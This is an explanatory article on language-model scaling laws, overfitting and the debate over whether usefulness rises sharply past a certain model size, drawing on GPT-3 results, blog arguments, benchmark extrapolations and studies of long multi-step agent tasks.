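# Does a Language Model Become Much More Useful Past a Certain Size, and Would a Model That Large Overfit?

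## What do scaling laws measure, and what would count as a phase transition or as overfitting?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and it writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. A scaling law is a formula that forecasts a model's prediction error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation used to train it. Researchers find the formula by training many models and fitting a curve to their errors.

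In 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws for language models and GPT-3, a model far larger than its predecessors. Some forecasters used these to argue that the usefulness of language models would rise sharply past a certain size, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature. One objection was that a model that large would have too little training text and would overfit, meaning it would learn accidental details of that text and do worse on new text. "Size", "useful", "phase transition" and "overfit" each have more than one meaning in these arguments.

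### Parameters, tokens and loss

The parameters of a model are the adjustable numbers inside it, which training sets. Their count, written N, is what "model size" means here. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. (They left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words, because the trends came out cleaner without them.)

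Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged 1.4 tokens, and their vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens. The dataset size, D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

Training is practice at next-token prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The training procedure looks up the token that in fact came next and nudges the parameters so that this token would have received more probability. The loss measures how far off the prediction was. For a single token it is

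$$\text{loss} = -\ln p,$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The unit is the nat. Suppose the text runs "the kettle is on the" and the next token is "stove". A model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Only complete confidence in the right token brings it to zero.

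The loss of a model is the average of this number over many tokens. A loss of 2.30 nats means that the model gives the correct token an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean). Some researchers instead report the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 10, the same uncertainty as a fair draw among ten tokens. Either can be calculated from the other, and *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), treats them as equivalent. Both depend on which text the researchers test on and how they split it into tokens, so a loss on computer code is not comparable to a loss on web pages.

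### What a power law predicts

For models with plenty of training text, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

with $N_c$ a constant of about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$. This is a power law: the loss varies as a fixed power of the size. Doubling N multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives 2.30 nats, the one-in-ten model from above. At 3 billion it gives 2.19 nats, and the typical probability of the correct token goes up from 10 per cent to a little over 11. The next doubling takes off another five per cent, and so on. Halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters.

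The five per cent is the same whatever size one starts from, so a power law has no special size built into it. The same pattern appears in the later Pythia models, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) fitted one power law, plus a constant, to their losses. The fit was nearly perfect ($R^2 = 0.9994$) and showed no break. The paper does argue that these models have a hidden transition, but in the relations between different abilities rather than in the loss.

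The added constant is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model, however large, could reliably predict which name a novelist will choose for a character. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), gives the law as a power of N plus this constant. The power law governs only the part of the loss above the constant. If 1.5 of the 2.30 nats were irreducible, a doubling that took five per cent off the remainder would bring the total down to 2.26 rather than 2.19. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of an irreducible loss within the range they studied, though they knew there had to be one.

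Size also costs computation. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training therefore needs about 6N operations per token, and in total

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. With the same amount of computation, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as much text. If a developer enlarges a model without cutting the text, training takes more computation, so the larger model in a comparison has often used more computation too.

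### Training loss, test loss and overfitting

A model can score well on its training text by memorizing it, so researchers keep some text out of training to test the model on. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million tokens for this. The loss on the training text is called the training loss, and the loss on the reserved text is called the test loss.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A model trained for four epochs on one billion unique tokens processes four billion tokens in total, and this total is D in the compute formula. The number of unique tokens also matters, because repetition gives the model more chances to memorise them.

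It is tempting to read overfitting off the gap between test loss and training loss, and this is misleading. Kaplan and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and found that the gap greatly overstated the damage. The better yardstick is the loss that the same model would have reached with unlimited data:

$$\text{overfitting penalty} = \frac{L(N, D)}{L(N, \infty)} - 1.$$

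Suppose a model has a training loss of 2.00 nats and a test loss of 2.60, and would have reached a test loss of 2.50 with unlimited training text. The gap between training and test loss is 0.60 nats, but the limited text raised the test loss by only 0.10 nats, or four per cent. Most of the gap arises because the model learned its training text unusually well, which does not by itself raise the loss on new text.

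The definition compares a model with itself, not with a smaller model. If a smaller model had no overfitting penalty but a test loss of 2.75, the overfitted large model would still predict better. The claim that a very large model would overfit is therefore weaker than the claim that it would be no better than a smaller one, and the objection to very large models depends on something close to the stronger claim.

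How much a model overfits also depends on how its developers train it. Methods that discourage overfitting are called regularisation. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one part. Early stopping ends training once the test loss stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues used ten per cent dropout and early stopping throughout, but did not tune the dropout as they varied model and dataset size.

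### Three different jumps

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state at a critical value of some quantity, as when gradually cooling water freezes at 0°C. Research on neural networks uses the term freely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of these networks, covers "phase transitions and emergence" under a single heading. For neural networks, at least three quantities can take the place of temperature.

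The forecasters of 2020 and 2021 were describing a phase transition in model size. They claimed that in a series of separate, increasingly large models, the small ones would be of little use and the large ones very useful. The literature on emergent abilities deals with jumps of this kind, where performance is near chance in smaller models and well above chance in larger ones.

A jump can also occur within a single model as it trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked a small model's output through training, counting correct and incorrect words and measuring word length and vocabulary variety. The output reorganised at a distinct point quite early in training. This is good evidence that learning can be sudden, but the parameter count never changed, so the result has no direct bearing on what a larger model would do.

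*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes an amount of training data below which a language model mostly memorises and above which it begins to generalise, or do well on text it has not seen. The change can be sharp. In experiments on transformers, the network design behind most language models, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that the loss on new cases dropped steeply once the variety of the training data passed a critical value. Lavie and colleagues review simplified mathematical models in which theorists can calculate such thresholds from the ratio of training examples to parameters.

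This last kind of jump fits poorly with the forecasters' claim, because larger size delays it. In the 2024 experiments, the critical amount of data rose with the size of the model. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found the same delay in larger text diffusion models, which learn to repair corrupted text. A "phase transition" of this sort is a reason to worry about overfitting, and it gives no reason to expect a leap in usefulness from size alone.

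Even for model size, whether a rise looks abrupt depends on how the graph is drawn. The best-known jumps were plotted against training compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by a fixed factor. A rise that looks abrupt on such an axis may span a tenfold increase in compute. A logarithmic axis is reasonable because developers scale up in multiples, but "sharp" then has to mean sharp per doubling. Good evidence that models become much more useful past a certain size would be a series of models that differ in parameter count and little else, whose usefulness barely changes over several doublings and then rises steeply over one or two.

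### Loss, score and usefulness

Scaling laws forecast loss. Researchers usually report benchmark scores, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, while people and firms pay for usefulness, which depends on whether the model can take over a piece of work and how much checking it still needs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether a lower loss would bring better performance on real tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, which is smooth in the aggregate and doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

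A model's loss is fairly closely tied to its benchmark scores as long as the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that under this condition, models with equal loss had similar abilities, whatever their size. But the relationship between loss and ability varied greatly from task to task, and on some tasks lower loss did not always mean greater ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a more consistent relationship, with training runs of every size falling on one curve of performance against loss. On the harder benchmarks, however, including mathematics and programming problems, the models' accuracy was close to random, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead. Those results compare one kind of loss with another and could not have shown a jump in accuracy.

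Loss predicts task performance less reliably when models are trained on different text. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows models with the same loss but different scores on two widely used tests, MMLU (exam questions) and BBH (reasoning problems). *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that loss and task performance are surprisingly well correlated, but calls the relationship "far from absolute".

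Today's models go through a second stage of training that the forecasters of 2020 did not have to consider. After learning to predict text, now called pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 study and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss a good forecast of a model's strength straight after pretraining. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, suggest how much the second stage can add. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower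 loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that, on OpenAI's own numbers, pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the two models were clearly not equally useful.

It is harder to measure how much a better score adds to a model's usefulness. In a test of coding agents described in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the best system passed nearly two thirds of the individual checks but completed only 8 of the 101 tasks. Which number matters depends on whether the customer can use half-finished work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that an autopilot is useless unless it is nearly perfect, while in scientific discovery any success rate above zero could be transformative.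 He thinks a model with a better score is probably a better model, but a small gain in score may make it much more useful or hardly more useful at all. He applies the same caution to prediction loss.

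## Who argued that usefulness would rise sharply with size, and what was their evidence?

In their 2020 scaling-law study, Kaplan and colleagues raised the possibility that usefulness would rise sharply with size. They drew a comparison with economic growth and warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", quoting a slogan from physics, "more is different". But they did not forecast a jump, name an ability that would appear, or give a size at which to expect one. Forecasters who expected a sharp rise took most of their evidence from the GPT-3 results, which OpenAI published a few months later.

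### The GPT-3 experiment

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same basic design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the series is close to what a test of model size requires, although the largest model took about 1,400 times as much computation to train as the smallest.

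The usual way to get a language model to do a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples, often thousands of them. Brown and colleagues instead put 10 to 100 solved examples into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. They called this few-shot learning, although the model's parameters do not change. In the zero-shot version, the prompt contains only an instruction. Avoiding fine-tuning makes a model useful for more tasks, because fine-tuning requires somebody to collect a dataset first, and for many small jobs nobody would bother.

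The loss stayed close to the earlier power law over another hundredfold increase in computation. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores. Sometimes the same prompt hurt a small model and helped a large one. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank prompt with examples cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent and raised the largest model's by 10 per cent.

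*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, describes researchers who found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text. One of them said that the growth "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", meaning that it was stable and predictable, which is nearly the opposite of the phase-transition analogy. The report also compares GPT-3 with its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. Because the two models differ in both size and training data, the eight-model series is better evidence about size.

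### The list of "phase changes"

The explicit claim came up in an online argument about the GPT-3 paper in 2020. The blogger nostalgebraist, who worked in machine learning, had called the paper disappointing. He said few-shot scores on many tasks had levelled off by 175 billion parameters and were still well below those of fine-tuned models. Scores on other tasks were too erratic to show a trend. He thought a few tasks, including translation, looked more promising.

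A commenter answered that a flat curve has two possible explanations. The design may be unsuited to the task, in which case more parameters will achieve little. Or 175 billion parameters may still be too few, and at some larger size performance will shoot up, "akin to something like a phase change in physics". The commenter thought that this had already happened on eight tasks:

- On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CB (whether a passage supports a statement) and the third round of ANLI (a similar test, written to fool language models), scores were flat or noisy up to 13 billion parameters and jumped at 175 billion.
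- On RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and WSC (which noun a pronoun refers to), noise gave way to "very regular improvement" from about 2.7 billion.
- On arithmetic, and on removing random symbols from a word, improvement sped up after 6.7 billion.
- On SQuAD v2 (finding answers in a passage), there was a jump at 1.3 billion.

Nostalgebraist wrote that he at first found the point fair and important. Then he went back to the graphs and decided that the supposed jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise". The SQuAD curve, for example, looked to him like a noisier version of the curves for the other five reading tests.

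*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) reprints the few-shot scores of the seven smaller models on four of the disputed tasks, so readers can check some of this. The last two rows below give the number of test questions and the resulting chance error (one standard error, in percentage points).

| Parameters | BoolQ | CB | RTE | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.1 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
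| 350 million | 60.6 | 58.9 | 48.4 | 60.6 |
| 760 million | 62.0 | 53.6 | 46.9 | 54.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 64.1 | 69.6 | 50.9 | 49.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.3 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.0 | 60.7 | 49.5 | 67.3 |
| 13 billion | 70.2 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 75.0 |
| Questions | 3,270 | 56 | 277 | 104 |
| Chance error | 0.8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Nostalgebraist was right about CB, which has only 56 questions, so two equally good models can easily score nine points apart. He was also mostly right about RTE, where the "very regular improvement" includes a drop to chance accuracy at 6.7 billion parameters. The WSC results support the commenter, since a rise from around 55 to 75 is too large to be luck. BoolQ also partly supports the commenter. Its plateau at 70 per cent is real, but with over three thousand questions, a later rise of several points would be too.

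But such a rise need not be abrupt. The graph has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of almost four doublings, so a score that improved steadily across the gap would look the same as one that jumped at 100 billion. The supposed changes also start at different sizes across the eight tasks, from 1.3 billion parameters to somewhere above 13 billion. Even if these were phase transitions, they give little reason to expect usefulness in general to rise sharply at one size.

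The two also disagreed about what the results were good for. Nostalgebraist expected people who wanted a task done to prefer fine-tuning, and there was good evidence for this at the time. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* describes PET, a fine-tuning method that needed only 32 examples per task. PET enabled a model about the size of the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 to perform about as well as the 175-billion-parameter one on SuperGLUE, the set of tests that includes the four in the table. The commenter did not really dispute the point about usefulness and granted that GPT-3 had no practical applications yet, but was interested in what larger models might do. So the best-known early list of "phase changes" was a list of abilities, and its author did not think that usefulness had jumped.

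### The comparison with brains

Another argument came from a participant in an online discussion of AI forecasts, who accepted that loss and SuperGLUE scores improve more and more slowly as models grow, but doubted that this was good evidence about economic value. A gorilla has 9.1 billion neurons in its cortex, 56 per cent as many as a human's 16.3 billion, yet a human is far more than twice as useful economically. If brains work like this, a modest increase in a model's size might increase its economic value enormously.

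The argument depends on human brains being larger versions of other primates' brains. The essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, thought that they more or less are, and that more powerful neural networks are likewise larger versions of weak ones. He also suggested why a little extra ability might matter so much. Chimpanzees manage most everyday activities about as well as people do, and the differences appear in rare, novel choices, where a single bad decision can have serious consequences, such as prison.

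Taken literally, though, the analogy implies too large a gain from a small increase in size. An increase from 9.1 to 16.3 billion neurons is a factor of 1.8. Six of the seven steps in the GPT-3 series were larger than that, and none produced anything like the difference between a gorilla and a person. When the parameter count rose tenfold, from 1.3 to 13 billion, the average SuperGLUE score went from 60 to 67. Neurons may also be the wrong thing to count, since parameters are more like the connections between neurons, and each neuron has thousands of those.

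The bigger weakness is that a gorilla and a human differ in much more than neurons. People have language, years of schooling and the knowledge accumulated by earlier generations. A person who grew up without any of these would still have 16.3 billion cortical neurons but very little economic value. In language-model terms, the human had far better training data. Economic usefulness also depends on being able to take instructions and work with others, so a gorilla might earn nothing even if its general ability were not far below ours. And two species provide only two data points, which fit a steep smooth curve as well as a jump. The comparison makes it plausible that usefulness need not be proportional to size, but it can't show where a sharp rise would come or whether size alone would cause it.

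### Many small jumps, or less noise?

Gwern made the fullest case that GPT-3 could do something new. He argued that GPT-2 had learned common tasks such as summarising, while GPT-3 had learned to follow directions and to pick up new tasks from a few examples. His explanation was that "the last bits are deepest". A model first learns the things that reduce its loss the most, such as which letters are common and how words are spelled. Understanding comes later and barely changes the average loss. For example, in a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random makes an error that any reader would notice, but this adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its loss over the whole sentence. Very small improvements in loss could therefore reflect most of what people mean by intelligence.

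GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, although Gwern wrote that it had halved. He compared GPT-2's loss in bits (about 3.3) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3. The correction arguably helps his case, because a smaller fall in loss produced the same gains, and the further 30 per cent fall he asked about would be at least as large as the last one.

Gwern's essay mentions a possible phase transition in arithmetic. A network can memorise many sums, but not all the sums on the internet, so after enough examples the simplest way to predict them is to learn to add. That describes a change within one model as it trains. It implies a threshold in size only if smaller models lack the capacity to learn addition. Gwern suggested that GPT-2 had been too small, though he allowed that it might only have needed longer training or more data.

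In a debate in late 2021, he said he believed the smooth loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each thing a model learns, whose plateaus and breakthroughs average out. If so, loss could follow a perfectly straight line on a graph without helping anyone predict when a model will be able to write software or break into a computer. He knew of nobody who had predicted in 2018 what GPT-3 would be able to do.

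Gwern's opponents in the debate replied that GPT-3 had put progress on a standard text-prediction test only one or two years ahead of schedule. They also found it suspicious that the jumps were always in things nobody could measure, and asked for a bet on a specific future jump. The request was fair, because Gwern's view is compatible with almost any smooth curve, so a smooth curve is no evidence for it. The evidence has to come from individual abilities, and in 2021 there were few good examples.

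By then, nostalgebraist (2021) had offered a rival account in an unfinished draft, *larger language models may disappoint you*. He argued that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, so that a model that seems to understand something 10 per cent of the time becomes one that seems to understand it 11 per cent of the time, and so on. His reason was theoretical. A model's worst predictions add the most to its loss, so extra capacity goes first to whatever it is worst at, and the model becomes passable at everything long before it becomes excellent at any one thing.

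Nostalgebraist also thought that prompts mislead people about small models. When a larger model does better on a few-shot task, it may have become better at the task, or only better at guessing which task the prompt is meant to specify. Experiments by another writer, janus, suggested that this had happened with French translation. Where a model had scored badly, it had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. Nostalgebraist ran his own test after OpenAI reported that models of 100 million parameters identify every US president as George Washington, while models of 3 billion get the presidents' order right. He gave the GPT-2 models a plain list of presidents and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. In the smaller models the right name was often among the top ten but not first, so a score that counts only first guesses would have missed it.

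Gwern's estimates, quoted by nostalgebraist, allow a rough comparison of the two accounts. Gwern counted how many computer-written poems he had to read to find one worth showing to people. The number was a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters, 50 to 100 with the largest, which had 1.5 billion, and about five with GPT-3. If we take "a few hundred" as 300 and "50 to 100" as 75, each doubling of parameters cut the reading by about a third in both steps. These are one man's estimates, and the models differed in more than size, but they suggest steady improvement with no jump at a particular size. The improvement could still feel like a leap, because most people would read five poems to find a good one but few would read 75.

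Nostalgebraist admitted one exception to his account, GPT-3's arithmetic. When he published the draft in November 2021, he added others. Preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests, had shown two example tasks improving smoothly and two improving suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He had not known of these results when he wrote that such sudden improvements were very hard to find. He predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine language work while little came of their abstract reasoning. He was wrong about the reasoning, which later models do well, but those models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success does not prove that size was the cause.

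*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from January 2022, accepts that GPT-3's scores for addition, subtraction and symbol substitution rose suddenly, but calls the label "phase changes" a "terrible abuse in terminology" because the rises are not discontinuous. That is correct as physics, but a steep continuous rise could matter just as much to someone deciding whether to use a model. One reader replied with a stronger objection to the phase-transition idea, that some of the jumps may come from scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

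The essay mainly argues that language models interpolate, meaning they fill in between examples they have seen and rarely find rules that hold beyond them, so making them larger should not produce a scientist. Another reader objected that no network sees enough text to literally interpolate between examples. If it interpolates in an abstract space it has learned, it is unclear what this prevents it from doing.

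The essay's most useful evidence is about profit, which the other arguments hardly addressed. Twenty months after the paper, the essay's author looked for a company making a profit from GPT-3 and found none. Microsoft did not release its first product based on the model, a tool that turned plain requests into formulas, until June 2021. For the following year, the author expected slightly better translation, summaries, video-game characters and code completion. Firms are slow to adopt new technology, so a lack of profit is weak evidence about what GPT-3 could do, but it does count against the idea that 175 billion parameters had made language models immediately and obviously valuable.

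### Extending the curves

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was the most careful attempt to forecast usefulness from the GPT-3 results. He plotted scores against loss rather than size because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens. This was far more than the small models needed according to the scaling laws of the time, so they looked too good compared with the largest. He then used the laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how many parameters, how much text and how much computation would be needed to reach a given loss.

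Raw accuracies are hard to compare, since guessing earns 50 per cent on a yes-or-no test and nothing on an open question. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score from guessing}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score from guessing}}.$$

On a test with four options and a best possible score of 100 per cent, an accuracy of 62.5 per cent becomes 0.5. He sorted the tests into eleven categories and gave each category equal weight, which removed most of the acceleration seen in OpenAI's own average. That average had curved upwards at the end partly because ten of its tests were arithmetic.

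Most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. The exceptions were ANLI, on which even the largest model had barely begun to improve, and arithmetic and word-unscrambling, which did not improve at first and then improved very fast. Finnveden thought these last two were narrow tasks that become easy once a model finds the trick to them. He expected most of the value to come from doing a wide range of things well, so the results made him think a big surprise from scale alone was less likely, though scaling might bring surprises if the most valuable work were like those two tasks.

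He still expected large models to be very useful. He thought a model that scored close to the maximum on all these tests could quite easily be adapted to customer service and telemarketing, to a personal assistant's scheduling, booking and routine email, and to research help such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing simple code. It probably could not do most human work. Reaching that level would take at least a thousand times more computation, which would cost about $1 billion, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more. He expected better methods and cheaper hardware to bring the cost of the larger amount down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. He also noted that existing models could already do some of this work if engineers fine-tuned them carefully. His forecast of much greater usefulness does not depend on the curves bending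 at any point.

Finnveden later checked his curves against new models: Google's PaLM in April 2022, then its successor PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2023. PaLM 2's average score was close to the trend, as far as he could judge from a leaked figure for the model's size. For GPT-4, he used an outside estimate of its training computation, about sixty times GPT-3's. GPT-4 did better than predicted on ARC (school science questions), worse on WinoGrande (pronouns) and DROP (reading with arithmetic), and as predicted on HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues). Its average was on the trend line, though he would have expected it to be slightly above, given improvements in training methods.

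This is good evidence against a sudden rise in average benchmark scores between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but much weaker evidence about usefulness. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than twenty tests he had been following, and on those four there was little room left to improve. None of them involved booking a meeting, answering a customer or writing a program.

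## How can a smooth fall in loss produce a sudden rise in usefulness?

Writing a program or booking a trip takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. A model that gets slightly better at each step may therefore get much better at the whole job. This is the simplest explanation of how usefulness could rise suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability $p^n$. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

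$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 |

If p, the model's accuracy on each step, rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model goes from usually failing a 20-step task to usually completing it. Raising p again to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but it also makes the feasible task ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the feasible length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

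If the steps are tokens, the loss on each one is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The probability of producing an exact answer of $n$ tokens is therefore $e^{-n\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss on those tokens. For a 20-token answer, a fall in $\ell$ from 0.105 to 0.010 nats raises this probability from 12 to 82 per cent.

But success need not rise sharply with each doubling of model size. To go from 10 to 90 per cent success on a 20-step task, a model has to cut its error rate per step from 10.9 to 0.5 per cent, a factor of about 21. For a 1,000-step task the factor is 22, so longer tasks require a larger model, but success on them doesn't rise more abruptly. If the error rate halves whenever the parameter count doubles, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes between four and five doublings. If the error rate falls by only five per cent per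 doubling, as the total loss does in the law of Kaplan and colleagues, it takes nearly sixty.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of model size on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

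All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, half the runs would have reached turn 69 without a mistake. Larger models lasted clearly more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first step. This is good evidence that size increases the length of the tasks a model can carry out, but four sizes in one family and three in another were too few even to fit a scaling law, let alone show a threshold.

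The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant p was wrong. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns at different rates. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Greater size had largely removed the difficulty of working with a long text, but not the tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this tendency, and were equally accurate whether the record was clean or entirely wrong.

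Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. When they had to answer immediately, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not add more than six numbers at 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176. The largest jump in this study of scaling therefore came from a change in how models were trained and used.

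The test was harsher than real work in one respect, because a single mistake ended the run. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and fix it. Where mistakes are easy to notice and fix, the success rate falls more slowly with length than $p^n$.

### Do real tasks fail one step at a time?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives more realistic software tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and run programs. It measures the length of each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) treated each minute of that time as a step with the same small chance of failure. This simple model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. It implies that if an agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time, it completes tasks about a third as long 80 per cent of the time,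 and tasks a seventieth as long 99 per cent of the time.

The predicted length for 80 per cent was somewhat too long. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tasks agents could complete 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50 per cent of the time. Ord changed his mind after seeing another researcher's analysis, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he came to think that an agent's chance of failing per minute declines during a task. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time, and much useful work needs that reliability.

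*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that these curves cannot establish a declining failure rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. If half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent chance of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 per cent, the average success rate is 39 per cent on 30-minute tasks and 27 per cent on 60-minute tasks. With a single constant failure rate, 39 per cent at 30 minutes would imply only 15 per cent at 60. An analyst might therefore conclude that agents become more reliable as they work, even though the failure rate within each task is constant in this example.

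In repeated attempts at the same task, which are more informative, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as the task went on. For the five strongest models in the older of two METR datasets, the attempts suggested a rising rate, as one would expect if one mistake makes others more likely. That result relies on assumptions the data cannot confirm, such as that a long task is like a short one that continues. It was also weaker in the newer dataset, where it depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

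Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same result. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 per cent of the sets of attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if attempts were independent. Success therefore depends heavily on which task a model gets, and less on luck. A forum post, *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing…*, suggests a reason by treating the error rate as the share of subtasks that a model has not yet learned to do. If a model can do 98 per cent of the subtasks in a field, it can do everything in a random 50-part task only 36 per cent of the time. The chance of success is still $p^n$, but trying again will not help much when the model lacks a skill the task requires.

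### Skills learned one at a time

If models acquire skills separately, each new skill could make some tasks feasible all at once. Gwern had imagined the smooth loss curve as the sum of many S-shaped curves, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned a similar idea into mathematics. They supposed that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that the share of tokens that need the k-th quantum is

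$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, every token depends on one quantum. The loss on a token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a smaller number, a, if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

with c a constant. To bring in model size, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, so the part of its loss above a falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. This has the same form as the scaling laws, although every quantum arrived in a jump.

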